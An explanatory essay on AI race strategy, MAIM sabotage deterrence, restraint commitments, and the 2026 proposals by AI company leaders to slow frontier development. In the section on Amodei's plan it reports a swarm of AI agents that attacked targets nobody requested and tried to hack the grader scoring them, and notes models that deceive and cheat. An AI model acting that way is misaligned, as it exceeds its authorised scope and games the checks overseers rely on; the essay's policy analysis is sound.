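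Military superiority may also not be enough to gain control. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political outcome it wanted in all three.

However, a country leading in AI could halt a rival's AI development without disabling its nuclear weapons. It could wreck the rival's data centres and bet that the rival would not respond with a nuclear attack. So even if Fearon is right about deterrence, an American project could still become able to stop Chinese AI development, at the risk of nuclear war.

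### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence should not race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

If superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to. The United States might hide its project, but data centres, power use and the movements of scientists would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be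 too close to leave the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing the American models.

A project that avoided war would still have to control the system it built, and a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals would match gradual progress, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The third danger is domestic, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China.

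Rendall and colleagues name three risks. Two of them, war and loss of control, overlap with Katzke and Futerman's. The third is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. They also explain that a war could start by mistake because governments can't measure AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might overrate its chances. Taiwan's chip factories also raise the stakes in a dispute that already worries both sides.

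Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they know less about controlling AI at every level of capability. Supporters of racing can reply that AI systems will speed up safety research too. That would help with technical problems, but laws, treaties and public debate wouldn't speed up to match.

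The trap argument is strongest against people who hold both assumptions firmly. Katzke and Futerman treat China as either aware or unaware, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to become aware late. An American government might reasonably want to build a lead before Beijing pays attention, but a crash programme would be likely to attract that attention.

### Whether to bet on restraint

Racers usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Which description is right depends on how good it would be to race alone and win. The table compares one country's payoffs in the racers' view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, with its payoffs in the two critical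 versions.

| Outcome for one country | Racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of rival restraint that justifies holding back | None is enough | 100%, for a tie | Above 11% |

The last row is calculated from the others. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then on Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p exceeds one ninth. These writers chose their numbers mainly to rank the outcomes, so the percentages are only illustrative.

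Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that, on their numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose China would hold back with 70% probability if the United States did, and with 30% probability if the United States raced. On their numbers, holding back would then be worth 2.1 to the United States and racing 1.6. On the numbers used by advocates of racing, racing would still be worth more, at 2.6 compared with 2.1.

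Katzke and Futerman also give a numerical example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would change their decision, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

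The best reply from advocates of racing is that such an agreement would not last. Aschenbrenner points out that Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat would be the only one with them. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble that world, since a few months' head start could be decisive.

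Katzke and Futerman reply that cheating would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that better algorithms could weaken this point. That seems to have happened already, because Kaplan's figures imply that a leading company could now hide a frontier training run among its ordinary work. Inspectors would probably need to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

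Another answer is that China will race regardless of what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can be certain of this, and they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain.

The argument about safety margins has held up less well. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, but the actual lead is nearer three months. Unless a national project could widen it a great deal, the United States would be racing with roughly the lead that he said left no margin for safety.

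### One project or several

A merged project could pool Western chips and scientists, and it could slow down without an American rival overtaking it. Intelligence agencies could guard it better than a company can guard itself. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought weighed these points in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake. She thought it could make racing and security either better or worse, but would clearly concentrate power.

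A merger would remove several checks at once. Researchers who objected to the project's conduct could no longer leave for a competitor. Officials would lose the rival AI systems, which Cotra argues are the only tools good enough to check the leading project's AI. Congress would keep its formal powers but might not know when to use them. Aschenbrenner himself says that Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

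He still prefers a government to a chief executive. He argues that the United States keeps its nuclear weapons under one chain of command, and that nobody thinks it would be safer to give several companies their own arsenals. The American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but long-established laws and norms have prevented that.

Those norms depend on people, though. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of others to go along, and they can refuse. A project that replaced them with obedient AI would remove that protection. Katzke and Futerman therefore want AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but they doubt that a hurried, secret project would get this right. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument in AI Frontiers, warns that traditional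 limits on the executive would become "merely advisory".

Allies could partly restrain a national project. If Taiwan belonged to a coalition whose members shared a supply chain, at least one smaller member could withhold chips. That leverage would last only until the United States could make the chips itself, much as Britain's share of the uranium protected it for only a couple of years.

### What the two governments are doing

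Neither government is publicly running a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The American companies remain separate, and the US government deals with them through voluntary agreements and occasional orders, such as the June directive against Anthropic. The dates Aschenbrenner forecast have not passed yet, but Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about political coalitions.

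American leaders talk about AI as a race. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration cites competition as a reason to avoid regulation. But it also allows H200 chips to be sold to the country's main rival, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed a lead of months would decide its survival. Even the Commission now has more ordinary concerns. Its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said in August 2026 that its most important recommendation was a national strategy for data, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 观察者网.

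Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people connected to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee is more suspicious of China's aims, and found that Beijing uses policy and capital to support open-weight models so that other countries will depend on them.

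These findings are compatible, because China can compete hard for customers and influence without running a secret project to build superintelligence. Such a project could easily be absent from public evidence, however. If the Chinese government believed that a short lead would decide its survival, it would probably stop its companies from publishing their best models, but they were still publishing them in December 2026.

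## Rivals' threats to sabotage a leading project

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the rival's project instead of trying to build its own first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers are already close to a standoff based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and should try to make it stable.

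### What MAIM threatens

If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would start with covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks if that failed, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Escalating gradually gives the leading state several chances to back down.

The argument that this already describes the world is that rivals have both a motive and the means for sabotage. An American superintelligence would endanger China whether it obeyed the US government or nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. Frontier AI development is also an easy target. Its data centres are huge and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful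 state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran showed how exposed data centres are by hitting Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payments across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In April an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so this was not an example of MAIM. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) thinks the strikes were meant to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans but failed.

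*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it, and that governments could deliberately improve both conditions. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss which projects they would attack, agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and eventually accept inspections. States would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing for a breakout. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited their defences against each other's missiles.

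### When an attack is worth the risk

A rival has reason to attack when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the attack works, q is the chance that the leader will otherwise subjugate the rival, L is the loss the rival would then suffer, and C is the loss it expects from attacking, including from retaliation. Suppose China counts subjugation as a loss of 100 and sees a 50% chance of it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

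| Attack | Chance it works | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 40 | 35 | 5 |

Both attacks meet the condition, but China would choose the cyberattack because missiles carry a much greater risk of war. If American companies improve their computer security until a cyberattack has only a 5% chance of working, its expected benefit falls to 2.5, which no longer outweighs its downsides. The missile strike is still worth 5, so it becomes China's best option.

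Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence will depend on the threat of physical attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. Some supporters of MAIM might therefore accept that companies should leave themselves open to hackers, but the same weak security would let others steal the models.

Thorough protection could remove the incentive to strike. If missiles had only a 40% chance of working, China would lose 35 by striking, to avoid an expected loss of 20. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe an alternative strategy of this sort, in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to deter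 conflict. The danger would come while the United States was putting these protections in place, because China would know that its missiles would soon be much less useful.

The value of p may also be lower than it looks, because an attack can damage a project without stopping it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart from a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both but has never halted AI development. If only half of the successful missile strikes in the example led to a lasting halt, China would avoid an expected loss of 20 and a strike would no longer be worthwhile. A delay is more valuable to a state that can use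 it to catch up or negotiate.

### The time left to act

Even a rival that would gain from attacking may act too late. A fait accompli succeeds if the leader, once detected, can reach dominance before the rival can decide and act.

Suppose the leader needs nine months to get from fully automated research to a decisive advantage, and the rival finds out after four, which leaves it five months to act. If the rival takes two months to decide and one to prepare, it can attack with two months to spare. But if the leader needs only four months and the rival finds out after two, the rival can't finish its three months of deciding and preparing in time.

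Escalating gradually also takes time. If the rival tries two milder kinds of sabotage first and waits six weeks to see the result of each, it needs six months in total before it can launch missiles, which is too long even in the slower case. So the gradual escalation that makes MAIM less dangerous works only if the intelligence explosion is even slower. Otherwise, the rival has to skip the milder steps or attack before it is sure. It could save time by planning in advance, but its preparations might alarm the leader.

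David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years. This is probably the most important factual disagreement about MAIM. Present evidence doesn't settle it, because METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is for research that people still direct.

The window also depends on how early the rival notices, and a rival that counts chips can miss a better algorithm. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model it had built cheaply. False alarms are dangerous too. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to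 superintelligence and attack.

Spying might make matters worse. A spy who gets close enough to measure a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods, so the rival can't tell whether the spy's government wants reassurance about that progress or wants to copy the work. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. According to Wildeford and Delaney, this worked because a nuclear attack was unmistakable, the victim could see it coming and knew who was responsible, enough weapons would survive to strike back, and nobody could intercept them all. Nuclear weapons also didn't launch themselves, and both sides understood the situation. They think AI sabotage clearly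 lacks several of these features and may lack the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has done to Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive an attack, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. The saboteur still needs to know when to act and to have an attack that works.

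The lack of a clear red line is a harder problem. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a leader can keep taking steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's AI already does part of the company's research, and a foreign government would struggle to say which further step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

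The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it seems, because a state gains little by slightly damaging a foreign power grid, whereas AI developers profit from every step towards full automation. The same American threat also creates a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American project, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack.

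MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them for frontier AI development. Other states could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but everyone would lose some benefits of advanced AI. MIRI also considers MAIM's plan for inspections circular, because a state is supposed to win access by threatening sabotage, but without access it may not know when a threat is justified.

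Spreading training across many sites would make a project harder to detect and attack. A project could also move its training into protected sites. For now the largest projects remain concentrated, and running huge numbers of AI researchers would take a great deal of compute. But the data centres they use also serve ordinary customers, so an attack could shut down hospitals and banks as well as a dangerous project. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

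Even a credible threat might not change the leader's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage has an 80% chance of working, a leader that goes ahead still has a 20% chance of success, which may seem well worth the risk of losing some data centres. Threatening wider attacks would deter it more but increase the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined leader, because the leader has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also say that the danger of war comes from the race itself and that critics wrongly blame MAIM for it. They are right that a state might attack a rival's project even if nobody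 had named the strategy, but their advice to leave projects vulnerable is a choice, and it could turn out badly.

### What China would expect and do

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tries to estimate how likely all this is. It breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

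He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely at about 70%. Chinese spies will probably follow American progress closely. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods can lead to superintelligence, and China may trust its nuclear weapons to protect it.

If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that its sabotage will delay American AI development by at least six months. The United States has overthrown governments before, so Chinese leaders would have reason to fear that it would overthrow theirs. But they would also worry about escalation, and might think they could catch up or steal the American models. He also sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but hawks might prevail, or officials might dismiss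 China's threats because it has failed to act on so many past "final warnings".

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), which includes a 17% chance that the sabotage happens and the United States refuses to back down. On Delaney's numbers, then, the path that could lead to a major war is about two-thirds as likely as the one that leads to a negotiated slowdown.

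Evidence from September 2026 suggests that Chinese officials fear American AI for narrower reasons. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cyber risks to China's infrastructure. The first danger he listed was to political security, through rumours and harmful information that hostile forces could spread cheaply. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China would not slow its AI development. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would have good reason to welcome a mutual slowdown, unless it believed the offer was a trick.

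### Several vetoes, or one

Under MAIM, several states have a veto over frontier AI development because each can reliably sabotage the others' projects, but none can decide alone how development continues. Russia could have a veto even without a competitive AI industry. Delaney thinks Russia might be more willing than China to use one, because it has less chance of catching up.

More vetoes also mean more chances for mistakes. If each of four states has an independent 5% chance per year of sabotaging the leader on a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 19% per year. A few officials in each government would make the decision, probably quickly and in secret, and the people whose data centres they hit would have no say. States without the means to sabotage anyone would have no veto. Wildeford and Delaney add that MAIM would preserve the current balance of power, including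 the power of governments that Americans might hope to see change.

The arrangement could still end with one state in control. If a state learned to protect its own AI projects while it could still sabotage everyone else's, it alone could block other states' projects. Better AI might make this possible by improving both defence and attack. A state could also sabotage its rivals while continuing its own work, although Delaney expects that to cause a violent response. Or it could agree to hold back and then race in secret. Inspections would make that harder, and sabotage might give states a reason to accept them. Without inspections, the last state whose project remained vulnerable would have to rely on the leader's promises.

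### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such promises believable. The goal is to prevent a war that starts because a rival expects the United States to "trample" it, meaning to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the rival's survival. In the attack condition, restraint works by lowering q.

A small change in China's estimates may be enough to make a missile strike not worthwhile. Say China sees an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it to trample China. Then q is about 51%, above the 44% needed to make a strike worthwhile in the earlier example. If American promises reduce the last estimate from 80% to 60%, q falls to 38% and the strike is no longer worthwhile. The cyberattack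 would remain worthwhile until q fell to 10%. Promises of restraint also can't reassure China that the United States won't lose control of its own AI.

If China is almost certain that the American government is aggressive, reassurance is much harder. A promise not to dominate is credible only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and its reputation at 20, it would make the promise, wait and then break it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a country that dominates the world has less reason to care what others think. Spending money now to show goodwill doesn't help, since an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a sincere one and would spend just as much. A government that sincerely means to hold back may also change its mind, or lose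 an election to a party that doesn't, which is called the "type shift" problem.

They consider several measures that the United States could begin soon, none of which would be enough alone:

- Diplomacy is mostly cheap talk, but regular meetings would give China fresh evidence of American intentions and a place to negotiate stronger commitments.
- AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Users can often get around such rules, though, and anyone with the trained parameters can cheaply remove them.
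- Chips could carry mechanisms that keep AI systems from gaining threatening abilities. The technology may take several years, and a system with no weapons skills might still make discoveries that lead to weapons.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Rivals may not notice that record, and power could change the officials.
- Agencies could adopt strict internal rules for using AI, with audits if anyone removes a model's safeguards. This would add friction and a small cost to breaking the promise.
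- The Pentagon could tell Congress more about its most secret weapons programmes, which might also alert rivals that new weapons are coming.
- Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force. A 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting over a week, a definition that a quick first strike by machines might escape. Current law also lets presidents keep covert operations from most of Congress indefinitely.

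The stronger measures would take some control away from the United States. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it had little power and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This would not rely on American voters to punish a broken promise. But the chips might be worth little to the United States compared with domination, and it might try to retake them by force. The host would also gain some power to halt American AI development, which the United States would be reluctant to grant to anyone.

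Weapons could have built-in constraints that let them fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to believe that most of the American arsenal worked this way and that nobody could fake an attack to unlock it. A constraint that disables a weapon outside a certain area would be easier to check. Alternatively, an American first strike could automatically shut down important American assets, such as military data centres. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States might build new AI systems that the mechanism didn't cover. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to give up so much sovereignty today. They offer these ideas for a time when the danger of a preventive attack has become much greater.

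## The leading companies' plan to slow down together, 2026

Under MAIM, states would hold back a leading AI project by threatening it. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow down by agreement instead, and asked their government to help. Their promises are voluntary so far, but the plan behind them also calls for a law that would let officials stop a company from training a model.

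### From a resignation to a plan

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced he was leaving Anthropic because he thought companies were developing AI irresponsibly (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

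In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman doubted that the staff of a laboratory close to AGI could restrain its leader by leaving. Coxon's departure did not stop Anthropic's work, but it drew much public attention, and within a week several heads of rival companies called for slower development.

Dario Amodei published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better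 aligned, could take over the entire internet.

When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense. Models were so weak then that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

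### The three steps

The first step is to place independent evaluators inside each company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models, and check that it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and in October it agreed to let METR do the work. The later steps depend on this one because a company that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that its competitors have slowed down too.

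In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

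Aschenbrenner's objection applies here too, since cheating could give a country a far bigger advantage than hiding a few missiles did. If two countries agreed to limit AI research to three times its old pace and one secretly ran at ten times, the cheater would gain seven months of old-pace progress on the other every month. Inspectors would therefore have to catch it quickly.

### The endorsements

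Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea of slowing down.

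Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. OpenAI had already slowed development of its Astra model in August because of cybersecurity concerns, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of another model. It also put off going public in 2026, while Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

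These endorsements committed the companies to little. None had agreed to a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of improvement or a minimum time between models, and each could still decide for itself whether it was going slowly enough.

### President Trump's answer

Trump opposed the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September he promised the government would not stifle AI or support restrictions on it, and said the United States was "leading by a lot". Later that day he met the heads of several companies and signed a voluntary agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the other signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Musk for xAI.

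The two-page accord describes four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
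4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord does not limit the rate of progress. A company could comply fully and improve its models ten times faster than before, as long as its controls worked. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise.

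The companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. The accord does say it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set the first deadlines under it.

### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary promises to legislation. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

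1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
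5. The law would pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

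Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company had used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

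The 14-day promise leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. The company decides which models advance the frontier, and it could divide one large improvement into several small ones. It also decides which research counts as improving capabilities. A new model might spend the two weeks on alignment research, much of which can also make AI more useful. Embedded evaluators could catch obvious evasion, but they would often face real disagreements over whether a project counts as capabilities research.

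### The case that the plan is too weak

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much time each measure would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and, later, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to the research milestone | Delay to the white-collar milestone |
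|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because the waits add up over successive models. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can start the run with better methods.

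Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks waiting periods are promising. But he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The United States doesn't have a lead of many years over China, so it can't slow down for that long by itself. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing to China.

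He would also rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's safety thresholds. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Officials would still have to tell research apart from other uses of the same chips, but this is probably easier than determining whether an alignment test is reliable.

Olle Häggström, another critic, is harsher. After the first essay, he compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude models lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, waiting 14 days for each gains humanity at most 84 days.

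That figure is also close to Anthropic's entire lead over its American competitors, which is about three months on public models. If Anthropic waited alone, it could therefore lose much of its lead while making the world only slightly safer. Lifland's lower estimates imply that if Anthropic alone took the longer wait, 60 to 90 days each time, it would lose about two months of its lead before the first milestone and all of it before the second. This may explain why Amodei recommends the longer wait for everyone and adopts the shorter one himself.

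Häggström doesn't accept this as an excuse. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. People call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against his arguments. In the earlier example of six equally dangerous projects, one company that stopped alone barely lowered the risk of disaster. The case for SURA therefore depends mostly on raising awareness. Essays have not persuaded governments, but a leading company that gave up its business out of fear might.

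Amodei's own theory points in the opposite direction. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers, and he says this works better for the company in the lead. He gained some evidence for this in the autumn, when OpenAI promised within hours to admit evaluators and the White House accord called for outside auditors 17 days later. But the strategy also requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race in order to slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this pushes others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough.

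### Why a joint slowdown needs a change in the law

If no company can sustain a slowdown alone for long, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down together. American antitrust law is an obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. An agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly would look similar. It would also save them enormous sums, since each company buys chips partly because the others do.

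Some critics distrust the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption partly supports this view. Any company can delay its own models and let evaluators in without asking its competitors.

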